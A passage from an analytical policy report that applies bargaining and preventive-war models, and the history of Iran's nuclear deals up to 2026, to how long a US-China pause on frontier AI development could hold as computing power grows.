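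Starting the payments early wouldn't reduce the later ones either. A provider that paid a level 13.6 a year from signing would still owe 13.6 a year from year ten onwards. If it values restraint at 12 a year, it would still want to stop paying.

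## Do rising states accept an early deal or wait for a better one?

A provider that doubts a bargain will last can also use force while the recipient is still weak. Political scientists have studied this choice between bargaining and force in wars and nuclear programmes. They usually describe a rising state, whose power is growing or would grow if it built a weapon, and a declining state, which would be worse off as a result. In a restraint bargain, the recipient is the rising state and the provider is the declining one.

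### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

War destroys things, so two states should always be able to divide whatever they are disputing in a way that leaves both better off than a war would. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that they may still fight because neither can commit to keeping that division later.

In Powell's model, two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. The whole flow is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today, where δ is again the discount factor. By fighting at date t, the rising state can guarantee itself a payoff of M₁(t), and the declining state can guarantee itself M₂(t). The argument has four steps.

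1. To prevent an attack today, the rising state must leave its rival at least M₂(t).
2. The most it can hand over this period is the whole flow, 1.
3. From next period on, it can get M₁(t+1) by fighting and will never accept less. The rival can therefore count on no more than B − M₁(t+1) from then on.
4. The declining state attacks if M₂(t) is larger than 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)].

Rearranging the last condition gives

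δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the increase in the rising state's guaranteed payoff over one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two states could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the increase is larger than the surplus.

An example with this report's own numbers shows why speed matters. Let δ be 0.9, so that B is 10, and let war destroy a fifth of the flow. If the rising state has a 30% chance of winning today, fighting is worth 2.4 to it and 5.6 to its rival, and the surplus from peace is 2. If its chance will be 60% next period, the left side is 1.92, slightly less than the surplus, and the two states can still avoid a war. If its chance will be 70%, the left side is 2.64, which exceeds the surplus, and the rival attacks. But if the rise from 30% to 70% took two equal steps, the left side would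 be 1.2 and then 1.04, so a bargain would be possible at each step.

In the 70% case, the rising state would willingly promise to be generous later. To keep its rival from attacking, it would have to give up the whole flow now and accept about 4.9 from next period on. But by then it could get 5.6 by fighting, so it would do better to break the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer such a guarantee to a war, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

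Powell also describes how war can occur without a sudden shift in power. A state may fight because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. A provider whose bill for benefits grew every year could likewise compare the cost of continuing to pay with the cost of one such attempt.

### Paying a state not to build

States choose whether to start a weapons programme, and it costs money, whereas some shifts in power, such as those caused by economic growth, happen whether or not anyone wants them. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, shows that this difference can make a lasting bargain possible, because the rising state doesn't have to promise not to use its power as long as it finds that building the weapon isn't worth the expense.

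The rising state doesn't build the weapon, and gets nothing for its restraint, if the declining state can credibly threaten war to stop it or if the weapon is too expensive to be worth building. Otherwise, the declining state immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts.

A simplified version, which is this report's own, gives the size of the concession. Suppose a weapon takes a year to build, costs k, and raises a state's yearly share of some disputed benefits from x to y. The state could take this year's concession, c, and build anyway. It has no reason to do so if

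c ≥ y − k·(1 − δ)/δ.

The last term spreads the cost of building the weapon over the years in which the rising state would benefit from it. With δ = 0.9, x = 20, y = 50 and k = 90, that term is 10, so a concession of 40 a year is enough. The rising state gets twice its present share without building the weapon, and the declining state concedes 10 a year less than it would have to concede to a nuclear-armed rival.

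The declining state would want a deal like this only if building the weapon were expensive enough. Here, conceding 40 a year from now on is worth 400 in today's terms, while refusing to concede more than 20 now and letting its rival build would mean conceding 20 this year and 50 a year after that, worth 470. If building cost less than 27, preventing it would take more than 47 a year. The declining state would then concede less overall by letting its rival build, and the rising state would do so. If building cost 270 or more, conceding 20 a year would be enough to prevent it.

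A deal requires a weapon cheap enough that the rising state can credibly threaten to build it, but expensive enough that the expense is worth avoiding. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that a rising state might therefore not want building to become very cheap, because its rival could lose interest in making concessions and gain a reason to attack.

Spaniel's deals also give the provider a reason to keep its side, which is hard to arrange, as the previous section showed. If the declining state stops its concessions, the rising state starts building, and both lose the money they were saving. This depends on the rising state always being able to build. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Spaniel's first explanation for why states proliferate despite the available bargains is that they expect to lose the ability to build later.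 Such a state has reason to act while it can, like a recipient that might lose its chance to break out.

The model also assumes that nobody can build in secret. If the declining state can't detect a programme, it may keep providing benefits in return for restraint it isn't getting, and the rising state knows this.

### Why deals might come early or late

In Spaniel's model, a rising state either has a deal or builds. Real programmes take years, so a government can refuse an early offer in the hope of a better one later. Bas and Coe study that choice in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They find that deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the threat behind it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a late deal will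 refuse an early one and continue its programme.

An earlier model by Bas and Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, shows much of the mechanism. A weapons programme has to complete two stages, and each year it has some chance of completing the next one. The declining state knows about the programme but only sometimes learns how far it has got. If the rising state gets the weapon, the declining state has to make permanently larger concessions.

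Without a deal, the declining state waits, then attacks when it learns that the programme has cleared the first hurdle or has heard nothing for so long that it assumes so. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance each year of clearing the first hurdle and a 10% chance of clearing the second. By Coe's formula, after three years without news the declining state should put the probability that the programme is in its final stage at 60%, and after ten years at 94%. It can therefore start a war over a programme that has not cleared the first hurdle. Coe sees Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria as responses to news of progress, and the crises over Iraq in the 1990s as the result of growing suspicion, which eased when inspectors found only rudimentary programmes.

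A deal is possible in this model only if there would otherwise be some risk of war. The deal must leave the rising state better off and the declining state no worse off, so it has to save something they can share. Because the programme itself costs nothing in this model, the only possible saving is the cost of a war. Spaniel's deals save the cost of building instead. The risk of war is therefore less essential when a programme is expensive.

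Once the declining state knows that a programme is in its final stage, two conditions decide whether a deal can hold. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100 a year and δ is 0.95. By fighting now, the declining state would get 80 a year less its own war costs of 6. The weapon would cost it a further 30 a year, and war would cost the two states 12 a year between them. Let q be the yearly chance that the programme succeeds. The threat of war is credible if

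74 + 19q·30 > 100 + 19q·12.

Here 74 is what fighting yields this year, and 100 is the most the declining state could extract by tolerating the programme for one more year. The factor 19q weights the later years by q, the chance that the weapon arrives now. The threat of war is credible if q is above about 7.6%.

The rising state must also prefer keeping the deal to cheating. If τ is the yearly chance of detecting a cheat, the condition is

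[q + τ(1 − q)]·12 ≥ q·30.

The term in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the declining state detects it or because the weapon itself reveals it. The 12 is the most a cheater can lose, since the declining state won't offer more in a deal than the two states together would lose by fighting. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The next table uses these numbers, which this report chose as illustrations.

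| Yearly chance that the programme succeeds | Would the declining state fight? | Chance of detection needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No deal |
| 10% | Yes | 17% |
| 20% | Yes | 38% |
| 30% | Yes | 64% |
| 50% | Yes | No deal, even with certain detection |

A slow programme doesn't frighten other states enough for them to support a deal, while a state with a very fast one is too tempted to keep going. Better detection of cheating always makes a deal easier in this model. Where no deal exists, better intelligence about a programme's progress has more mixed effects. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, warn that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, because a state that expects to learn more can wait longer before attacking.

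### How the later offer spoils the earlier one

An early deal depends on the threat that a state caught cheating will eventually face war. But if the state cheats and reaches the final stage, both sides would be better off with a new, more generous deal than with a war. The rising state can foresee this, so it has no reason to fear the war and has a strong incentive to cheat on the early deal or never accept it. Coe suggests that some governments might pursue nuclear weapons mainly to get a better offer for stopping.

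The later offer also determines the least a recipient will accept early. Suppose a recipient with r = 5% expects to get 13.6 a year permanently if it holds out for five years, but would lose 5 a year to sanctions in the meantime. By this report's own calculation, an early deal has to offer it at least 9.5 a year. If it saw a 30% chance that holding out would end in a war that left it with nothing, 6.3 a year would be enough. The threat of conflict reduces what an early deal must offer, but only if the recipient thinks the provider would choose conflict over providing the benefits.

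The provider's concern for other cases might make the threat believable. The United States deals with many possible proliferators, and if it rewards one for cheating, the rest will expect the same. Coe thinks this could make punishment worthwhile even when it hurts the provider, though the model doesn't include it.

The gap between early and late deals probably has a similar cause. Halfway through a programme, the declining state may not yet be worried enough to go to war, while the rising state has already made too much progress to stop for fear of sanctions alone. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) fits this reading. It finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have not halted weapons programmes already under way, and argues that their successes are mostly hidden, because a state that gives up its plans for fear of sanctions never has them imposed.

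Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the history of deals over states' nuclear programmes and found support for them. The 2016 article likewise found that a programme's progress, and what intelligence services believed about it, explained how most confrontations with a potential attacker turned out. This evidence is useful, but there have been few nuclear programmes, and a handful of cases can fit several theories. Coe warns in his dissertation that chance explains much of what happened in each case. He also calls it "deeply flawed" to enlarge the sample by treating every year of a programme as an independent case. I would treat the pattern of early and late deals as no more than a reasonable working hypothesis.

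### Is the best moment to bargain in the middle?

Tristan Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015) argues that many states stop for years just short of a bomb because they are using the option to build one as a bargaining chip. In Volpe's account, their leverage instead peaks when they first learn to make bomb material, by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) calls this the "Goldilocks zone".

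A state that bargains with its nuclear programme must convince others both that it could build a bomb and that it won't if they grant concessions. Each technical advance strengthens the threat but makes the promise harder to believe, so the state has to accept more intrusive limits to reassure others. Programmes also become harder to stop as they mature. Volpe expects progress beyond the first enrichment or reprocessing plant to bring diminishing returns.

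The evidence comes from detailed studies of Japan, North Korea and Iran, based on archives and interviews. In the 1960s, Japan used the prospect of going nuclear to press the United States to return Okinawa. These cases show governments using their nuclear programmes as leverage, which a correlation couldn't show, but three countries are too few to establish where leverage peaks.

Bas and Coe expect a state to get a more generous deal as its nuclear programme nears completion, while Volpe expects a worse one. They may disagree partly because Volpe subtracts what a state gives up to reassure others. A state could therefore receive more late in its programme and still gain less overall, because it had to dismantle so much to get the deal. They also divide a programme into stages differently. Volpe places a first enrichment plant in the middle of the scale, but Bas and Coe might well call the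 same programme rudimentary.

The two accounts still differ on a state that has built several plants but is years from a bomb. Volpe would expect it to strike a somewhat worse bargain than before, while Bas and Coe would expect it to wait.

### Iran from 2013 to 2026

Iran has gone through nearly every stage these theories describe. In 2005, when it had only a small pilot enrichment plant, it turned down a European offer of trade and technology in exchange for giving up enrichment. It then spent eight years expanding its enrichment program.

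By November 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and American officials thought it could make enough material for one bomb in two or three months. Iran then agreed on an interim deal with six world powers, in which it froze the main parts of its programme and got rid of its most highly enriched uranium in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief over six months.

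The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, which lengthened the time it needed to make material for one bomb to about a year. The powers lifted their nuclear-related sanctions and let Iran continue enriching at a low level. Iran had therefore won better terms on enrichment by holding out since 2005, as Bas and Coe would predict, but it endured years of severe sanctions in the meantime. The case also fits Volpe's finding that an advanced state can still reassure others if it gives up a lot upfront for modest rewards.

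President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. This is what Spaniel's model predicts when concessions stop, except that Iran expanded its programme without building a bomb.

Talks in 2021 and 2022 aimed to restore the terms of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran's programme was by then far more advanced, so those terms may have offered it too little. But Iran also wanted a guarantee that no later American president would withdraw again. The American government couldn't give one, and a larger offer would not have solved that problem.

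By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that month and the United States joined in, although Washington and Tehran had been negotiating since April. The attacks fit Bas and Coe's 2016 model, which predicts that a state will watch a rival's weapons programme for years and attack when a weapon seems close.

The next attack, by the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026, is harder to explain that way. The programme was already badly damaged, and *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026) points out that nuclear talks were under way again. The attackers also wanted much more than to stop a bomb. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) lists destroying Iran's missile programme and navy and changing its leadership among the original aims.

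The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026. According to Axios' *READ* (2026), it declared the war over, opened sixty days of nuclear talks and waived sanctions so that Iran could sell oil in the meantime, with large economic incentives to follow if Iran signed a final deal. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reported that the United States also committed to ending all types of sanctions, including UN sanctions. For now it would only waive them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

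In return, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). JINSA's *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026), which is very critical of the memorandum, takes this to mean no enrichment-related activity during the sixty days. Iran also agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under international supervision. It had offered to dilute its 60% uranium before the war, according to *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (DeCamp, 2026).

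| Date | State of the programme | What Iran was offered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Two or three months from material for one bomb | About $7 billion in relief for a six-month freeze |
| July 2015 | Frozen at roughly the 2013 level | An end to nuclear-related sanctions, and some enrichment |
| 2021–22 | Enriching to 60% | A return to the 2015 terms |
| June 2026 | Damaged by two rounds of attacks, with enriched uranium left | Oil waivers at once; an end to all sanctions and large incentives later |

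The 2026 offer to Iran went further than the 2015 offer, although Iran's nuclear programme was in worse shape. That doesn't fit a simple rule that more progress brings a larger offer. The most likely explanation is that Iran had more to trade than nuclear restraint, because the memorandum also called on it to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. A recipient of AI benefits could also gain leverage from something unrelated to AI, such as control of a critical mineral.

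Lincy and Caves objected in late June that the bargain would give Iran an economic windfall while Iran gave up little. JINSA, also a critic, took some comfort that the United States had not yet done anything irreversible and could still walk away. That possibility would worry a recipient, particularly one that had seen the United States walk away in 2018. The memorandum left the hardest issue, whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, to the talks on a final deal.

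Iran's experience supports the claim that waiting can improve an offer, but it gives much less support to the idea that waiting leaves a state better off overall, since Iran endured years of sanctions and two rounds of attacks while it waited. Changes of US president also seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of centrifuges, and none of these models includes elections.

North Korea made its bargain earlier, agreeing in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors, which would arrive much later. The reactors fell years behind schedule, the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment, and the deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Volpe contrasts North Korea's willingness to make promises in 1994 with its reluctance to disable a more advanced programme in 2007.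 The case also shows that a deal can fail when the largest benefit comes last and the provider is slow to deliver it.

### What changes when the prize keeps growing

In Coe's model, the balance of power shifts only once, when the rising state gets the bomb, and the declining state then makes larger concessions. This limits what the rising state can gain by waiting for a later deal. Frontier AI has no comparable endpoint, because each generation of systems may be worth more than the last. A rising state can turn down this year's offer expecting a better one next year, and may be right to do so several years in a row.

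In the ten-year example from earlier sections, breakout is worth 100 at signing, so a provider might offer 5 a year. Suppose the recipient expects that refusing now would get it 13.6 a year from year ten, when breakout is worth 272. That later deal is worth 165 today even if the recipient gets nothing in the meantime, so it should refuse the 5 a year. It would not have this reason to refuse an early deal that already promised 13.6 a year from year ten. A provider can therefore remove much of the advantage of waiting by writing the later offer into the early agreement, as long as the recipient trusts the provider to pay.

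When the prize keeps growing, states also have to pass Powell's test repeatedly. Gan's model leaves out this difficulty because its payoffs are fixed. AI could cause a jump in power with every major advance, whereas a bomb causes only one. How much a state gains in a single period depends on the length of the period, which in practice is the time its rival needs to respond. If AI development speeds up but governments don't decide any faster, gains that once came in small steps will add up to one large jump before a rival can respond.

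Falling costs weaken Spaniel's kind of bargain. In the example above, a deal was possible when the weapon cost 90 to build but not when it cost less than 27. By an earlier section's estimate, the cost of training a model of fixed ability could fall 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of 90 would drop to 20 in a year, and the provider would no longer save enough by paying. A long halt could therefore eliminate the savings that made the agreement worthwhile, and the agreement would need some other benefit, such as avoiding an AI catastrophe.

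The threat of conflict is also a poor basis for a deal with China. Attacking a nuclear-armed state would be extraordinarily dangerous, so China would have good reason to doubt the threat. The threat of sanctions is more believable but a weaker deterrent. Smaller recipients have more to fear from both, but their breakout payoffs are probably already lower.

The state ahead might also need persuading. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a state with an 80% chance of winning an AI race could still prefer a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader didn't prefer one, the state behind could offer it concessions. The leader would then receive the benefits, unlike in the bargains described so far, and would have the stronger reason to wait for a better offer as its lead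 grew.

Volpe's problem of reassurance is likely to be worse for AI. Iran could ship its uranium abroad or dilute it while inspectors watched. A recipient can hand over its chips, but it can't prove it has deleted every copy of a trained model, and its researchers will remember what they learned. The further it has advanced before signing, the less it can convincingly give up. This gives a provider a reason to make a serious offer early, even if the recipient would rather wait.

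## How long could an AI pause hold while computing power grows?

When two states pause frontier AI development, each needs enough time to react if the other secretly continues. The response window is the time a compliant state has to respond before such a breakout becomes decisive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this window changes when both states keep installing chips during the pause. In the main example, both governments would willingly join the pause at the start, but neither can count on it after about nineteen months, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their AI systems has not changed.

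In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI once AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning. Neither country pays the other, and both continue their safety research and plan to restart after 36 months.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × gap.

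The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes in a month. If own research adds a constant amount a each month and the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower draws level after

(1/δ)·ln(1 + δG/a) months.

To illustrate the formula with this report's own numbers, suppose the gap is 29.4 units, the follower's research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap a month. The follower then catches up in about 12 months. It gains 4.9 units in the first month, about 3.9 of them from diffusion, and would catch up in six months if it kept that pace. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so after six months about 9 units remain and the follower is gaining only 2.2 a month.

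Gan takes both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up from judgments in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and offers about a year as a guess for how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Both of Gan's figures can hold only if diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops, a share nobody has measured. With the same twelve-month catch-up, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

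The size of the lead is easier to check than the catch-up time. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the leading American models. We can infer little from this about the catch-up time. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese progress into "homegrown" and "US-derived" parts, which correspond closely to Gan's two terms. Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up after an American halt, half of Gan's figure, and the difference matters a lot.

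A leader can therefore halt alone for at most twelve months. It can slow down for longer, because in Gan's calibration it keeps its lead indefinitely if it spends at least about 0.86% of its computing power on research. But if the leader slows alone under a rule that caps its own monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world rises from 80% to 97%, because the rule delays the leader when AI is most dangerous and lets the follower catch up.

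A joint pause works much better, lowering the risk from 80% to 27% if it lasts 12 months and to 7% if it lasts 24. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing AI also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

During a joint pause the gap G stays constant, but the follower's potential research speed grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme launched a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one launched at signing.

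In the example above, doubling a from 1 to 2 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's fuller model, in which computing power also grows during the breakout, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The time doesn't halve each year because part of the catch-up comes from diffusion, which more chips don't speed up.

An inspector who compared the two countries' models two years after signing would find the same gap as at the start. Only the speed of a possible breakout would have changed, whereas in Powell's model of war power shifts visibly. The gap between the models is therefore a poor guide to how much time a government has. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at signing but too slow a year later.

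The assumption that computing power doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is rather high for the world as a whole. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about that fast, but in November 2026 it put the growth of total capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. The relevant growth in the model is in the chips that a government could divert to a secret programme. For China, that growth depends on export controls and on Huawei.

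### What each side would gain by cheating

To find out when the shorter window becomes a problem, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each can expect half of that control. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

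| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other pauses (breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (race) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances (waiting) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument and states that no evidence guides those assigned to survival and control. With these values, each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

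Monitoring changes this if it finds a secret programme in time. Let m be the average number of findings a month, so that the chance of catching a breakout within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely finding, the compliant country restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would give the compliant country only 0.6. A country therefore complies if

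e^(−mw)·3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw))·1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

In this deterrence bound, 2.2 is the gain over a race from an uncaught breakout, and 1.5 is the gain from cooperation. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring also costs each country 27m. Neither will join the agreement if what remains is worth less than a race, so

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, or m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.056.

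This is the participation bound. Both bounds can hold only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.056, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which the agreement can no longer hold.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
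|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this model, the two countries could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the monitoring would cost so much that both would rather race. The agreement therefore fails some time before a breakout would be too quick to deter.

Even before month 18.9, "deterred" means only that cheating is a bad bet on average. At signing, the cheapest monitoring that achieves this has only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time, so a government that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three. By this report's calculations, the most that either country would pay for monitoring at signing would raise that chance only to 49%. I doubt that many defence ministries would accept those odds. A government that insisted on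 90% would need more than three times as much monitoring as either side is willing to fund.

Passing both tests does not guarantee cooperation either. If each government expects the other to cheat, racing is still its best response, so the model shows when a pause is possible but not whether the two governments would achieve one.

### What moves the date

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but month 18.9 depends on the numbers Gan chose. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

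| Change to the main example | Last date at which the pause can hold (month) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
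| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Diffusion supplies none | Never possible |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 45% | 25.7 |

With cheaper monitoring, the pause lasts almost to its planned end at month 36. After month 31.8, a breakout would not have time to succeed before the scheduled restart.

Gan doesn't report a case with slower growth in computing power. Refitting the equations to the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured moves the last date to about month 26, by this report's approximate calculation. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating engineering to surpassing human experts, from 18 months to 36, only moves the date from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

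In this model, near equals find an agreement harder, even though neither has a lead to protect. A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches a stationary leader, while one that does most of its own research keeps its speed and gains fully from every new chip. At signing, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin.

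Scher and colleagues guess that catching up would take six months, which leads to the same result. That is below the 6.89-month threshold, so on Gan's other numbers no pause between the United States and China could hold even on the first day.

If the two countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring deters it. Gan therefore also considers a different test, in which a breakout is decisive only once it produces a certain lead, measured in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is decisive, the pause is never possible. If a twelve-month lead is needed, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if an eighteen-month lead is needed, until month 22.8.

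This matters for the main example too, which counts a breakout as decisive when the follower overtakes a frozen leader. But a leader that is overtaken for a while isn't necessarily defeated. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out all 36 months would pass the leader's frozen systems, but the leader would still reach expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower would have lost its source of diffusion and its research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace. So the main example applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for military advantage. If only reaching expert-beating AI first matters, a follower's breakout isn't decisive in this calibration, and the time limit on the pause hardly matters.

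The leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Export controls mainly slow the follower's research, while better security mainly reduces diffusion. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one, especially deserves attention because it may contribute a lot to diffusion and is relatively easy to fix.

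*AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, would regulate the breakout window directly, as the 2015 Iran deal did with its one-year margin. It would set the permitted level of AI so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, and would lower that level if breakout became faster. The long target allows for error, since a window that experts estimate at three years might really be one. It would also leave far more room than Gan's twelve months. But the permitted level might have to be below that of existing systems, and the proposal suggests destroying some of the best models of autumn 2026. A government would probably find that harder to accept than a freeze.

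### Safety research that both sides must match

In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could commit the follower to matching the leader's safety research, with compliance verified alongside the pause. In the simulations, matching lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, lowering it to 6.8% and raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breakout relatively less attractive and increases the monitoring cost each side will accept, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the pause can hold until month 25.5. The gain remains unless checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

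Checking may be harder than that assumes. AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from research that makes AI more capable, because most projects will mix the two. It proposes that companies publish the work instead, so that any company that used its safety budget to build better AI would share the results with every competitor. Its modelling assumes that spending 25% of a company's computing power on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capabilities. In Gan's model, safety research does not advance capabilities.

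A deeper problem with the result is that a follower's researchers would keep what they had learned after it broke out. Gan assumes that matched research makes only cooperation safer, because a follower that breaks out returns to its own safety programme. If the retained knowledge reduces all three risks in the payoff table by 32%, I calculate that cooperation is worth 2.60, breakout 3.52 and a race 1.38. The critical window rises to 12.6 months, because breakout becomes more attractive and the threat of a race becomes a weaker deterrent. That is longer than the follower's window at signing, so the pause is never possible. The truth is probably between the two cases, since some safety work would be specific to systems that a cheat no longer used. But I wouldn't count on matched safety research to extend a pause until somebody has modelled what each side keeps when it leaves.

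### When the race is too frightening to restart

The 10%, 20% and 40% in the payoff table are meant to describe risks as governments see them. In the scenario that supplies Gan's other numbers, the risk of catastrophe is much higher, at 75% if one country develops AI at full speed and 80% if both race from the start of the pause.

At that level of risk, the threat to race if a rival cheats is no longer credible. Racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting for the rival to finish is worth at least zero, so a leader that discovered a secret programme would do better to let it run. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it from starting one.

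Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable, after 6.1 months in Gan's calculation. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the pause can then hold until month 10.4. The two governments would somehow have to get through the first six months without effective deterrence. The pause probably stops holding earlier than in the main example because the same research also makes breakout safer.

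Fear of AI reduces the value of breakout, but it also weakens the punishment when the punishment is a race. Less fear does not solve the problem either. If the 75% is really 25%, a race carries a risk of only 28%. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, and the pause can hold only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost, or month 5.3 at half that cost. The payoffs in Gan's main example fall between the high-fear and low-fear cases, in a range that happens to suit an agreement fairly well.

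### If breakout also becomes more valuable

Gan keeps the payoff from breakout at 3.2 throughout. The following calculation, which is this report's own, lets it rise while the window shrinks.

Let T be the breakout payoff and leave the other payoffs as they are. The deterrence and participation bounds can both hold only if

ln[(T − 1)/1.5]/w ≤ 1.5/27,

which is the same as

T ≤ 1 + 1.5·e^(w/18).

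With the follower's window at each date, this gives the largest breakout payoff that the agreement can withstand.

| Months into the pause | Largest breakout payoff the pause can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 |
| 6 | 3.65 |
| 12 | 3.42 |
| 18 | 3.23 |
| 24 | 3.06 |

Raising T from 3.2 to about 3.9, an increase of less than a quarter, rules out cooperation from the start. A gradual rise in T shortens the pause. With growth of 5% a year, the pause can hold until about month 13 instead of month 18.9, and with 10% a year, until about month 10.

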